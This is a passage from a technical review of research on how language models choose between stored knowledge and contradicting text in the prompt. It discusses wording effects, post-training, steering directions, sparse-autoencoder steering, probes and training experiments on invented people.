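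Qwen3-14B never resisted in the standard version, but it resisted on 71% of the prompts when it had to finish the plain sentence and on 95% when the sentence began with "Of course". Qwen3-32B rose from 2.1% in the standard version to 95.2% with "Of course". The paper's abstract gives the largest change as 80 percentage points, which is close to the result of the first test, on Pythia models. Qwen3-14B's 95-point change comes from a later test of all 31 models. The effect was much smaller in the GPT-2 models, where the best and worst wordings differed by 7 to 16 points.

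Simple copying does not explain the Qwen3-14B result well. The plain sentence repeats the form of the false statement, and this kind of repetition made GPT-2 copy more in the experiments on competition between answers. Yet Qwen3-14B resisted the false statement far more with the plain sentence than with the question. One possible reason is that a statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, in which the answer should come from the text, whereas "Of course" introduces something everyone is supposed to know. Fouilhé and colleagues leave open which properties of the wording are responsible.

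Some of the changes are harder to describe as a choice of source. In one test, the researchers placed about 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question, and Pythia-2.8b's rate of yielding rose from 29% to 93%. When the prose came before the false statement instead, the model yielded only about 41% of the time. In Qwen3-4B and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model, the same prose between statement and question reduced yielding by 28 and 39 points. Plant biology seems to give a model no reason to trust or distrust a claim about Poland's capital, so wording probably also affects yielding in ways unrelated to its meaning.

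### How the speaker expresses the belief

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* examined wording more systematically. It took 3,462 facts from PopQA and stated a false alternative to each in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 statements. The wordings included citing an authority, reporting a rumour, giving an order, sounding unsure and talking as if to a child. After each statement, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, which in the Polish case would be whether Warsaw is the capital and whether London is. The model counted as yielding only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second.

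The analysis covered 16 models and included only facts that each model had judged correctly beforehand, so missing knowledge cannot explain the results. The models answered "yes" or "no", so they could not yield just by copying the word "London". Differences between the 19 forms must therefore involve more than a higher score for the supplied name.

Six forms ranked as significantly more persuasive than chance across the models: child-directed speech, commands such as "Remember that", formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four ranked as significantly less persuasive: counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, expressions of doubt and questions.

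Much of this is what a competent reader would do. Someone who says "My brother believes the capital is London" does not commit to the claim, while someone who says "Suppose the capital is London" invites the listener to answer as if it were true. A model that then says London is the capital is doing what the speaker asked and may not have been misled. The models' responses to commands and child-directed speech are less reasonable, since neither gives any evidence for the claim. These results fit the view that models respond to cues about what the speaker wants as well as what is true.

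### What post-training changes

If post-training sets a general level of trust in the prompt, it should shift a model's resistance in the same direction on every topic. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with their post-trained versions on six kinds of fact. The table gives the average change in resistance, in percentage points.

| Kind of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
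|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Authors of books | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founders | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |

The Instruct versions of Ministral-3 come closest to a general shift, resisting contradicting text more than their base models did on every kind of fact. But the Reasoning versions, which Mistral built on the same base models, mostly resisted less than those base models did, so the same pretraining can lead to either more or less resistance.

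The averages also hide large differences between kinds of fact, including in the direction of the effect. Post-training lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's resistance on authors by about 60 points but raised its resistance on capitals by 5. In the 14-billion-parameter model, resistance rose by 7 points on authors and fell by 26 on capitals. A single level of trust for each model cannot produce this pattern. The level of trust would have to depend on the kind of fact as well, or post-training would have to change how easily the model recalls some facts.

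*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* found a more consistent effect. Most instruction-trained models yielded no more often than their base versions. Qwen3-8B was the main exception, whose instruction-trained version yielded 18.1 percentage points more often.

### A single direction that carries the choice

If models represent which source to use, researchers should be able to find that representation and change it. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for it by training models to switch sources when instructed. Each question and its contradicting passage appeared twice, once with an instruction to use only the passage and once with an instruction to ignore it. A model scored a point only if it answered both versions correctly, so a model that always followed the passage would score zero. After training, the chat version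 of Llama 3.1 8B scored about 95%.

The researchers then took the outputs of attention layers at the last token of a prompt with one instruction and copied them into a prompt with the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the supplied answer did not become readable at that position until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that the middle layers record which source to use and that later layers fetch the answer from it. Such a record would be unnecessary if the answers competed directly.

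To isolate the record, they looked for one direction in the hidden state after layer 16. Let h be the hidden state at the last token and u a direction of length 1. The amount of h that lies along u is the single number u·h. The researchers adjusted u until swapping this number between the two versions of a prompt, and leaving everything else in h alone, made the model switch answers. They could then remove the instruction from the prompt and set the number by hand:

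h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu,

where c = 6 should make the model use the passage and c = −6 should make it use its memory. In the Polish case, the same prompt should produce London with the first value and Warsaw with the second. This worked for both values on 83% of the questions, compared with about 95% when the trained model had written instructions.

The same direction also worked in models without this training. In the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering along it produced the right answer both ways on 73% of questions, far more than written instructions achieved in that model. In the base model, it scored 0% with no examples in the prompt, but with ten worked examples it did better than in the trained model. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across versions of the Llama model, how well a version followed the instructions correlated at 0.908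 with the size of its gap in u·h between the two instructions.

The paired prompts contain the same question and passage, so the model knows the fact equally well in both. The direction therefore cannot simply measure how well the model knows the fact. This is good evidence that a model can represent the choice of source separately from its knowledge.

This experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when nobody gives an instruction. The researchers found the direction in a model they had trained to make this choice, and they picked the values 6 and −6 because these worked well on a separate set of questions. The method also worked in the ordinary chat model, which shows that the direction can control the model's answers, but not that it normally does. The control worked better when the model could copy the supplied answer than when it had to reason from the passage.

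### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) used a different method, SpARE, in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. It requires no training of the language model and no instructions about sources. They gave a model many contradicting passages and sorted the cases by whether it had yielded or resisted. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity best indicated which group a case belonged to. Some were more active when the model yielded, and others when it resisted.

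To make the model resist, SpARE weakens the first set and strengthens the second. Suppose a feature linked to yielding has the value z and averages m in cases where the model yielded. SpARE subtracts the smaller of z and m, so the value never falls below zero. If a feature linked to resisting is below its usual level in cases where the model resisted, SpARE adds the difference. It then converts these changes into a change in the hidden state, multiplied by a chosen strength. To make the model yield, SpARE strengthens the first set and weakens the second.

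The table shows the percentage of correct stored or supplied answers on NQSwap, a collection of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer.

| Model | Stored answer, no steering | Stored answer, steered to memory | Supplied answer, no steering | Supplied answer, steered to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.2 | 43.8 | 41.7 | 69.3 |
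| Gemma 2 9B | 26.3 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 73.8 |

Steering moved the models in both directions, but more easily towards the text than towards memory. Zhao and colleagues found the same imbalance with every other method they tried. Both halves of the edit were necessary. When they only removed the unwanted features, the models gave neither answer correctly, and when they only added the wanted ones, the models did worse than without steering. When they edited one layer at a time, the middle layers worked best. They chose layers 13 to 16 for Llama 3 8B, close to where Minder and colleagues found their direction in the related Llama 3.1 8B.

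SpARE's results would look much the same whether these features represented a choice of source, an estimate of the model's knowledge or a mixture of the two. Cases in which the model followed the contradicting text probably included more facts that it knew poorly, so some of the selected features may respond to weak knowledge. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the question and passage the same.

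SpARE can change more than 50 features in a single layer. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) examines which of them affect whether the model yields. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B with one feature at a time, most had little effect, but a few worked better alone than the whole set did. Some features with little effect had ranked above the most useful one by their correlation with yielding, so that correlation was a poor guide to a feature's influence.

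Zhang and colleagues looked for the important features by strengthening each one and recording which others became more active. They favoured features that many others activated, and kept those in the layer with the strongest effect and in the layers before it. This left only eight features in Gemma 2 9B. The method is meant only to make models give up their stored answers, and the researchers tested it on questions where the model had previously kept its stored answer.

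Across three models and two collections of questions, the new method made the models switch to the supplied answer about 67% of the time on average, compared with 57% for SpARE. More than half of the gain came from Gemma 2 9B on one collection. The new method also reduced accuracy less when the passage did not contradict the model. On NQSwap, SpARE lowered Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 77% in this case, while the new method's smaller set of features left it at 99%.

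Zhang and colleagues also found that strengthening one of the key features made most attention heads in a later layer attend more to the answer supplied in the passage. More attention to "London" makes it easier to copy, so a setting for which source to use could work by changing how strongly the model copies. In that case, the setting would control the competition between the answers rather than replace it.

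### Why famous facts still resist more

Nearly all of these results are compatible with the view that confidence matters. Instructions, wording and post-training may change how often a model yields on average, but they do not explain why a model given the same instruction yields more often on some facts than on others. Pythia-12b, for example, resisted far more often on the most common countries than on the rarest, although the wording was the same for every country.

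The earlier formula lets a setting and knowledge strength both affect the outcome if its first term varies between prompts:

ln [P(yield) / P(resist)] = A − βs,

where A combines the effects of the task, the wording and the model's post-training. Let s be 0 for the least popular facts, 1 for the middle tier and 2 for the most popular, and let β be 0.6. The table shows how often the model would yield for four values of A.

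| Setting | Least popular | Middle tier | Most popular | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 6 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.6 |
| A = 3 | 95.3% | 91.7% | 85.8% | 9.5 |
| A = 0.24 | 56.0% | 41.1% | 27.7% | 28.3 |
| A = −3 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3.2 |

Knowledge has the same effect on the log odds in every row, so the odds of yielding are always 3.3 times as high for the least popular facts as for the most popular. But the effect in percentage points is large only when the setting makes yielding neither almost certain nor very unlikely. The third row closely matches Llama's rates under the own-knowledge instruction, which were 55.9%, 39.4% and 27.3%. At the first row's rates, an experiment with 100 questions would probably find that the model yielded every time and that popularity had no effect.

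This weakens Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that the instruction matters more than anything else in the study because it moved yielding by 29 to 94 percentage points. The instruction's effect was very large, but the size of the popularity effect in percentage points depends on the average rate of yielding under each instruction. Comparing the two effects in points may therefore make knowledge look less important than it is.

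The formula also makes a testable prediction. If the setting and knowledge simply add together, the ratio of the odds of yielding for the least popular entities to the odds for the most popular should be the same under every instruction. For DeepSeek, this ratio was 5.0 under the own-knowledge instruction and 2.4 after the model had stated its own answer. For Llama, the corresponding ratios were 3.4 and 4.7. These differences may be chance, because the instruction experiment had so few questions per tier. A larger experiment might find that an instruction changes β as well as A, which would mean that it alters how strongly the model's knowledge affects its odds of yielding.

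Qwen3-14B offers another test because its resistance on the plain sentence is 71%, which leaves plenty of room for rare and common countries to differ. Its rate on the question is near zero, too low to show much of a difference. If the two groups of countries did not differ on the plain sentence, β would be close to zero for this model, as the flat rates of its base version already suggest.

A defender of the third view could reply that the setting need not be the same for every fact. A model might process a false statement about a famous country as a trick question and the same statement about an obscure one as useful information. But the model would then need some way to tell facts it knows well from facts it does not, which is the internal estimate of knowledge proposed in the first view. Researchers could check this with Minder and colleagues' direction by leaving out the instruction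 and measuring u·h for famous and obscure facts with the same wording. If the value moved towards memory as facts became better known, the choice of source would depend on knowledge. If it stayed the same while the model still resisted more on famous facts, the extra resistance would have to come from something else, such as stronger recall.

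## Which internal measurements predict yielding

Each of the three views implies that different measurements should predict yielding. If an internal estimate of knowledge determines whether the model yields, a measurement taken before the model processes the false sentence should show which facts it will give up. If the stored and supplied answers compete directly, that measurement could also predict yielding because it would reflect the strength of the stored answer, but the strength of the supplied answer should matter just as much. If instructions and framing determine the outcome, confidence should predict little, and it would be more useful to measure which source the model has chosen.

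Readings taken after the false sentence need the most caution, since they may already reflect the answer.

### The probability of the stored answer

The most obvious candidate is the prior-answer probability. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested it in *ClashEval* on more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. They asked each question without a passage and averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer. Then they supplied a passage containing the answer, which they had usually altered. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and gave people and places slightly different, very different or comical names, such as "Sandy Bubbleyumya" for the tennis player Sandy Gumulya.

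Three of the six models gave access to token probabilities: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by probability and fitted a line to the share of replies in each bin that followed the passage. The slope was negative in all six subject areas, ranging from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, a model followed the passage 4.5 percentage points less often for every ten-point increase in probability.

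A slope describes averages, so it does not show how well the probability predicts single cases. A rough calculation can fill this gap. If the probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, which Wu and colleagues report is nearly true, then

AUROC = 0.5 + b / [12m(1 − m)],

where b is the size of the slope and m is the overall share of cases in which the model follows the passage. GPT-4o followed the passage about 61% of the time when it contradicted an answer the model had right. With m = 0.6, the steepest slope gives an AUROC of 0.66 and the shallowest gives 0.53, barely better than guessing.

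The effect was weaker for news than for dates. The news stories came from March 2024, and without a passage GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of the news questions correctly, compared with 54% of the date questions. When a model has no stored fact, the probability of its answer reflects only its confidence in a guess, which may explain the weaker effect for news.

Probabilities are also hard to compare between subjects. GPT-4o gave its answers about sports records an average probability of 0.50 and got 62.8% of them right. Its answers about names had an average probability of 0.85, but only 44.5% were right. The form of the answer may explain part of this mismatch, since the digits of a race time are harder to predict than the later letters of a surname.

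Missing knowledge may account for some of the slope, as it may in the PopQA experiment. GPT-4o followed the passage 90.3% of the time when its own answer was wrong and the passage was right, compared with 61% when its own answer was right. The binned analysis does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so the slope may partly come from low-probability answers being wrong more often.

Wu and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt, telling GPT-4 either to stick strictly to the passage or to use its own judgement. Under the looser instruction, GPT-4 followed the passage less often, and the rate fell more steeply as the prior-answer probability rose. The additive formula for setting and knowledge predicts the same pattern when a strict instruction pushes the rate of yielding towards 100%, so the steeper fall doesn't necessarily mean that the looser instruction made confidence more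 important.

### Agreement between sampled answers

The probability of one answer does not show whether the model's other attempts agree with it, so Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured semantic entropy, or how much a model's answers vary in meaning, in *DYNAMICQA*. They put each question ten times, without a passage, to three models of about 7 billion parameters and grouped the replies by meaning. They then gave the models a Wikipedia snippet containing either the original answer or a similar one substituted for it.

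The score for the snippet's effect compares the model's distribution of answers before and after the snippet. It resembles Du and colleagues' persuasion score but uses groups of sampled answers instead of the first token. For Llama 2 7B on 2,495 facts that can change over time, the score's correlation was 0.003 with semantic entropy, 0.101 with the subject's popularity, and −0.27 with the number of edits to the fact's Wikidata entry.

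The near-zero correlation for entropy is weaker evidence against confidence as a predictor of yielding than it looks, because the score measures how far the answers moved, and a model that starts out sure has further to move. In a simplified case with two possible answers, suppose yielding leaves the model 95% sure of London. The divergence is 0.83 if the model began evenly divided between Warsaw and London, and 2.65 if it began 95% sure of Warsaw. A model could therefore yield on every fact it was unsure about and only 31% of the facts it was sure about, yet have the same average score for both groups.

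A regression in the same study largely avoids this problem by comparing the cases in which Llama 2 adopted the snippet's answer with those in which it kept its own. The coefficient for entropy before the snippet was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, and the coefficient for edits was −0.08. The paper also describes the outcome of this regression as the persuasion score, but the intercept of 0.87 matches the share of persuaded cases in the two groups, which suggests that the outcome is whether the model yielded. If so, an increase of one standard deviation in edits lowered the chance of yielding by about eight percentage points, while the same increase in entropy changed it by a fraction of one point.

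There is still reason to doubt that the test was fair. The models knew few of the facts, answering at most 13% of the questions correctly without a snippet. In many of the persuaded cases, then, the model must have picked up an answer it had lacked. With so few well-known facts in the data, a measure of confidence is unlikely to show that models resist text contradicting such facts.

The entropy figures are also higher than ten samples should allow. Ten samples can form at most ten groups, which limits the entropy to ln 10, or about 2.3, but the study's averages run from 10.4 to 19.0. Its formula uses the probability of each complete reply, and a long reply has a low probability even if the model is confident of its meaning, so differences in length could have hidden a real relationship with yielding. The result is good evidence that this score does not predict which snippets a model will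 accept, but weaker evidence that the model's certainty about its answer is irrelevant.

### Why changeable facts were harder to override

Marjanović and colleagues' other main finding challenges the confidence account more directly. They counted a fact as static if its Wikidata entry had no edits and as temporal if it had several. They took disputed facts from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, where editors had repeatedly reversed one another's changes. The table shows how often the models switched to the snippet's answer, in percent.

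| Model | Static facts | Temporal facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5 | 51.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.5 | 44.8 | 59.5 |

A contradicting passage changed the models' answers less readily for facts that change over time than for facts that never change. One would expect the reverse, because training text contains several versions of a changing fact, which should make a model less sure of it. Augenstein, who took part in the study, later described the same pattern and said that facts that never change are easy to override.

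The argument against confidence assumes that the models were less certain of changing (temporal) facts than of static ones, but the study's measurements do not clearly show this. Without a snippet, Llama 2's semantic entropy was slightly lower for temporal facts than for static ones (17.35 against 17.71), while in the other two models it was slightly higher. Given the problem with length, these small differences are weak evidence about certainty.

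Direct competition between the two answers offers another explanation. The researchers found that when the models had only the question, they gave the snippet's answer a lower probability for temporal and disputed facts than for static ones. In the Polish example, London would start with a lower logit, so copying would have to add more before London overtook Warsaw. The models could therefore resist more on changing facts without being more confident in their own answers. Measuring only the strength of the stored answer would not reveal this.

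The role of edits also conflicts with Jeripity Venkata's result, in which the edit count had no predictive value of its own. This could be because that experiment used mostly unchanging facts, where edits may largely reflect corrections and tidying, or because the newer experiment used much stronger models.

### Probes for the source of an answer

Probes score much higher than probability or entropy at predicting yielding. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) built prompts such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of" for four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They first asked each model for its own answer, true or not. For the false statement, they chose an answer to which the model gave a very low probability, to avoid any it might have stored as an alternative.

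The researchers labelled each case by whether the model gave its stored answer or the supplied one, and discarded cases where it gave neither. They then trained linear probes to tell the two outcomes apart, testing each probe on a different kind of relation from those it was trained on. Both outcomes were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best probe was right 87% of the time. It used layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B at the last token of the relation in the question, which is the "of" just before the answer.

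The hidden state at that position has to contain information about which answer the model will give. The 87% figure shows that a linear probe can find this information and that it takes a similar form across relations. It does not show that an earlier confidence level led the model to one answer or the other. Probes also did better than chance earlier in the prompt, at "Japan", but the model had already processed the contradiction by then.

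Tighidet and colleagues included a reading from the first token, before the contradiction, where the probes did no better than guessing. They meant this as a check that the probes were not simply learning the subjects for which the models resist contradiction. It is a poor test of whether the model has an estimate of its knowledge before the contradiction. At "Elvis", the model has processed neither the surname nor the relation, so it cannot yet have an estimate of how well it knows Elvis Presley's citizenship. A reading at the first "citizen of", just before "Japan", would be much more informative, because by then the model has everything it needs to recall the fact.

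The label in this experiment depends on how the conflict ended. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) object that prompts with such conflicts mix up the source of an answer with the way the model resolves a contradiction. They built AttriWiki, a collection in which each example has only one usable source. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage. If a model could, they removed the name so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in for the model to read.

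Their probes reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96. Macro-F1 gives each class a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the two classes' scores. A perfect result is 1. The probes scored highest at the last token of the name, by which point the model had already produced the name. At the first token of the reply, the better probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93. Classifiers that used only the wording of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some, but not most, of the signal.

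In AttriWiki, the model always knows the names it produces from memory and has always failed to recall the names it reads. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the model knows the name, much as the known-entity features do. To test this, Boer and colleagues gave the models questions they could answer from memory, along with a passage containing the answer. A probe that only detected whether the model knows the name should have classified most of these cases as memory. The actual probe classified 87.1% of them as reading.

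The researchers conclude that the probe detects which source the model uses. The test rules out that the probe measures only knowledge, but the reply doesn't show which source the model used, because memory and the passage give the same answer. The probe might partly detect that the answer appears in the passage. When the researchers put the correct answer into an unrelated passage that didn't support it, the linear probe's score fell to 0.724 and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541. However, on known facts with irrelevant passages, the linear probe still classified 92% of answers as coming from memory, so the presence of a passage alone is not enough to mislead it.

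Neither kind of probe measures the model's confidence before it sees the contradiction. Tighidet's probe works best after the contradiction, when the model is about to answer, and Boer's was trained on cases without any contradiction. Applying Boer's probe to conflicting passages would at least show whether the two detect the same thing. If its output at the first token of the reply matched the answer the model went on to give, that would be evidence that both probes detect a common representation of the source, but not that this representation estimates what the model knows.

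### Knowledge before the passage and confidence after it

Probing a model on the question alone avoids the problem of timing. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to predict whether six models would answer a question correctly, using hidden states and logit-lens readings from the start of the reply. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the logit-lens classifiers were right 73% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. The AUROCs, which don't depend on how often a model is right, ranged from 0.75 to 0.85.

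Readings from early layers predicted whether the model would be right nearly as well as those from late layers, so this information is available well before the model finishes computing its answer. The internal-estimate view requires this sort of signal, but a model that is right about a fact may still yield to text that contradicts it.

Liu and colleagues had most of what they needed to test the link. They also gave the models passages in which another language model had replaced the correct answer with a false one, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell by about half, from 70.8% without a passage to 35.8%. One could take the questions it answered correctly without a passage, sort them by the score from the bare question, and see whether it kept the high-scoring answers more often. Instead, they mainly analyzed whether the model's internal state differs between good and bad passages.

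For that purpose, they combined two quantities measured with the passage present:

score = E − λP.

E is the similarity between the hidden state of the reply and the parts of the passage it attends to most. P is how much the feed-forward layers change the answer shown by the logit lens, taken as a sign that the model is using stored knowledge. The constant λ puts E and P on the same scale. Averaged over four models, the score was higher for the correct passage than for the false one in 79.2% of cases.

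The study compares two passages for the same question. A user normally has only one, and the study gives no threshold score above which the passage's answer is likely to be true. A correct passage also tends to agree with what the model already knows, so the score may reflect that agreement rather than how sure the model was of its stored answer.

Stated confidence did much worse. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave a higher rating with the correct passage than with the false one in only about 20% of cases. The calculation counts a tie, such as a rating of 100 both times, as a failure, and ties could account for many of the failures. A score below the 50% expected from guessing therefore doesn't show that the models were more confident when misled. Even so, a user could not rely on a low rating to reveal a false passage.

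The models' ratings distinguished correct passages from irrelevant ones more reliably. They were higher for the correct passage in 66% of cases when the prompt included the model's own answer, and in 79% when it did not. A false passage is on topic and supplies an answer of the right kind, which may be enough to make the model sound confident. Similarly, in Marjanović and colleagues' study, adding a snippet usually lowered the semantic entropy of the sampled answers, even though half of the snippets for static and temporal facts contained a replaced answer. Low uncertainty after a passage can simply mean that the model has accepted it.

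### Changes in uncertainty during persuasion

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) looked for a link between uncertainty and persuasion in newer models. They used 12 health claims, ranging from the false claim that 5G signals break up human DNA to overstated but partly reasonable claims about diet and exercise. A model first rated its agreement with each claim on a seven-point scale. It then received a counter-claim that it had written itself. The counter-claim was attributed to one of four sources and supported by one of four kinds of evidence. The weakest combination was an anonymous Reddit user with a small pilot study, and the strongest was the World Health Organization with a large randomized trial.

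For two open models, they also recorded the probabilities of the seven ratings at the token where the model chose one. Let H be the entropy of those probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let C be the model's stated confidence. Their first measure is the gap between stated and internal certainty,

gap = C − (1 − H),

which is positive when the model claims more certainty than its probabilities show. If it states a confidence of 0.9 and H is 0.4, for example, the gap is 0.3. Their second measure is the size of the change in H between the original rating and the new one. The table shows how each correlates with the size of the model's response to persuasion, first with ordinary correlations and then with correlations between ranks.

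| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B, ranks | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in certainty | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Change in entropy | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Qi and Lerman conclude from the ordinary correlations that the gap predicts yielding in Qwen, while the change in entropy predicts it in Llama. The rank correlations make this difference less clear, because the change in entropy is the better predictor in both models. All of the relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.18 explains about 3% of the variation.

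Even these figures are hard to interpret because of how the study scores persuasion. It divides the shift in the model's rating by the strength of the attempt, which is the source level multiplied by the evidence level. A two-point shift therefore scores 2 after the weakest attempt and 0.125 after the strongest. On some claims, Grok-3's scores for the least authoritative source were 2.00, 1.00, 0.67 and 0.50 as the evidence improved, although the rating shifted by two points each time. An internal measure could correlate with the score only because it responds to weak sources, even if it is unrelated to how far the rating moves.

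The correlations also use the absolute value of the score, so a model that becomes more attached to its original view counts the same as one that yields. The results differ between kinds of claim. In Qwen, the gap in certainty correlated with the response at 0.45 on overstated claims but at −0.41 on clearly false ones. Qi and Lerman attribute the negative figure to noise, because Qwen hardly moved on the false claims. The 192 observations come from only 12 claims, so a few unusual claims could easily produce such differences, and the usual significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

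The change in entropy also cannot be used to predict which claims a model will give up, because it can be measured only after the model has read the contradicting text. A model that changes its rating usually changes its distribution over the ratings too, so some correlation between yielding and the change in entropy is almost inevitable. Qi and Lerman claim only an association and leave interventions to later work.

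### Whether a readout keeps its meaning once text is added

A researcher could train a confidence probe on bare questions, then apply it after the false sentence to see whether the model remains sure of Warsaw. This works only if the probe's direction in the hidden states still represents confidence once the text is there. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it always does.

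They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and looked for a direction that separates factual answers from non-factual ones. They showed the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by either "Yes" or "No", and fitted the direction to the hidden state at that last word. Let φ be the resulting score for an answer. For each question, they took

φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)

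and added up the differences. A positive total means that the direction ranks true answers as more factual, and a negative one means that the ranking has reversed.

In the first test, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and asked for opposite answers. Within three exchanges, the ranking reversed, even for science questions that the researchers had not used to fit the direction. The direction may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to pick out the true answer in both.

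The new direction still failed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed one conversation about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The direction ranked answers to general science questions roughly as before, but its ranking reversed on questions related to the conversation. Scripts from other models had a similar effect, so the reversal did not depend on the model having written its side of the conversation. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

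The contrast between general and relevant questions is the most important result for a knowledge conflict. After a researcher adds the false sentence about Poland, the confidence probe might work perfectly on unrelated facts but still give a misleading reading for Poland's capital, the one fact the sentence contradicts. A high reading might then mean that the model is sure of London. A reversed reading could also mean that the model's internal state has changed, and the probe alone is not enough to distinguish this from a change in what the direction represents.

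Lampinen and colleagues studied factuality over whole conversations, so their result does not show that a confidence probe fails after one false sentence. The weak effect of the story suggests that text has to get the model to play a role before such large changes occur. But until someone tests a confidence probe on prompts that include contradicting text, it is safer to measure confidence on the question alone.

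### The measurements and the four tests

The table applies the four tests for a mediating signal: (1) it varies with knowledge strength, (2) it predicts yielding in advance, (3) it adds predictive power beyond popularity and prior-answer probability, and (4) changing it changes yielding. None of these studies altered the signal it measured to try to change yielding, so test 4 is unresolved for all of them.

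| Measurement | Study | Timing | Result | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-answer probability | Wu and colleagues | Before the text | Slopes from −0.1 to −0.45 | 2, weakly |
| Semantic entropy | Marjanović and colleagues | Before the text | Correlation of 0.003 with the shift in answers | None |
| Classifier for correct answers | Liu and colleagues | Bare question | 73% to 78% accurate on correctness | 1, in part; 2 untested |
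| Source probe, conflicting text | Tighidet and colleagues | After the text | Up to 87% accurate | None |
| Source probe, one usable source | Boer and colleagues | During the answer | Macro-F1 up to 0.96, without conflicts | None |
| Score for use of the passage | Liu and colleagues | After the text | Correct passage higher in 79.2% of cases | None |
| Gap in certainty | Qi and Lerman | After the text | Correlations of 0.18 and 0.04 | None |
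| Change in entropy | Qi and Lerman | Before and after | Correlations of 0.12 and 0.19 | None |

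## Experiments that change knowledge strength or the internal signal

A measurement can predict when a model will yield to contradicting text even if what it measures doesn't cause the yielding, so researchers need experiments to find the cause. By controlling what a model learns, they can test whether stronger training on a fact makes the model resist text that contradicts it. If it does, they have to change an internal signal in a model that has already learned its facts to test whether the training works through that signal.

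### Training on invented people

In ordinary text, famous countries differ from obscure ones in many ways besides how often people mention them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* by inventing 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. They trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on biographies of these people. To create a conflict, they took a biography that the model had not seen, replaced its facts with random alternatives and asked about the person.

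In the simplest corpus, each person's facts appeared only once per document. The model learned to recall them but never learned to use a passage, so it always kept its stored answers. In a second corpus, each document contained two differently worded biographies of each of three people, in mixed order. A model has to recall a birth city the first time it appears but can copy it the second time. This model learned to copy first and to recall later.

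When a passage contradicted what the second model knew, the model consistently gave the passage's answer, even though its knowledge was very firm. Without a passage, it assigned the correct answers about people in its training data an average probability of 0.998, with an entropy of 0.011 nats. Strong training on a fact is therefore not enough to make a model resist contradicting text.

Kim and colleagues then gave each fact in the leading biography a 1% chance of being replaced with a wrong one, while keeping the later biography correct. As training went on, this model came to give its stored answers more often than the contradicting answers in the text. Its average probability for the stored answers was 0.997, almost the same as that of the earlier model, which had followed the text instead.

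The researchers attribute this to errors limiting how often copying works. If 1% of the earlier facts are wrong, copying is right 99% of the time, so a model that recalls a fact more reliably than that is more accurate when it relies on its memory. In the corpus without errors, copying never fails, so nothing in training teaches the model to rely on memory instead.

The errors also made the model worse at using passages in general. When the researchers asked about people who were not in the training data and supplied a correct biography, the model answered only 31.5% of questions correctly at the end of training. A model that copied whenever its own knowledge was weak should have done much better. But this model had learned about everyone in its training data well, so training did little to teach it when copying was still useful.

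### Common and rare people

Kim and colleagues gave the model such a reason by making some people far more common than others. The frequency of the person at rank r was proportional to 1/r, so the most common person appeared 100 times as often as the hundredth. With this corpus and the same 1% error rate, accuracy on unfamiliar people rose to 84.0%.

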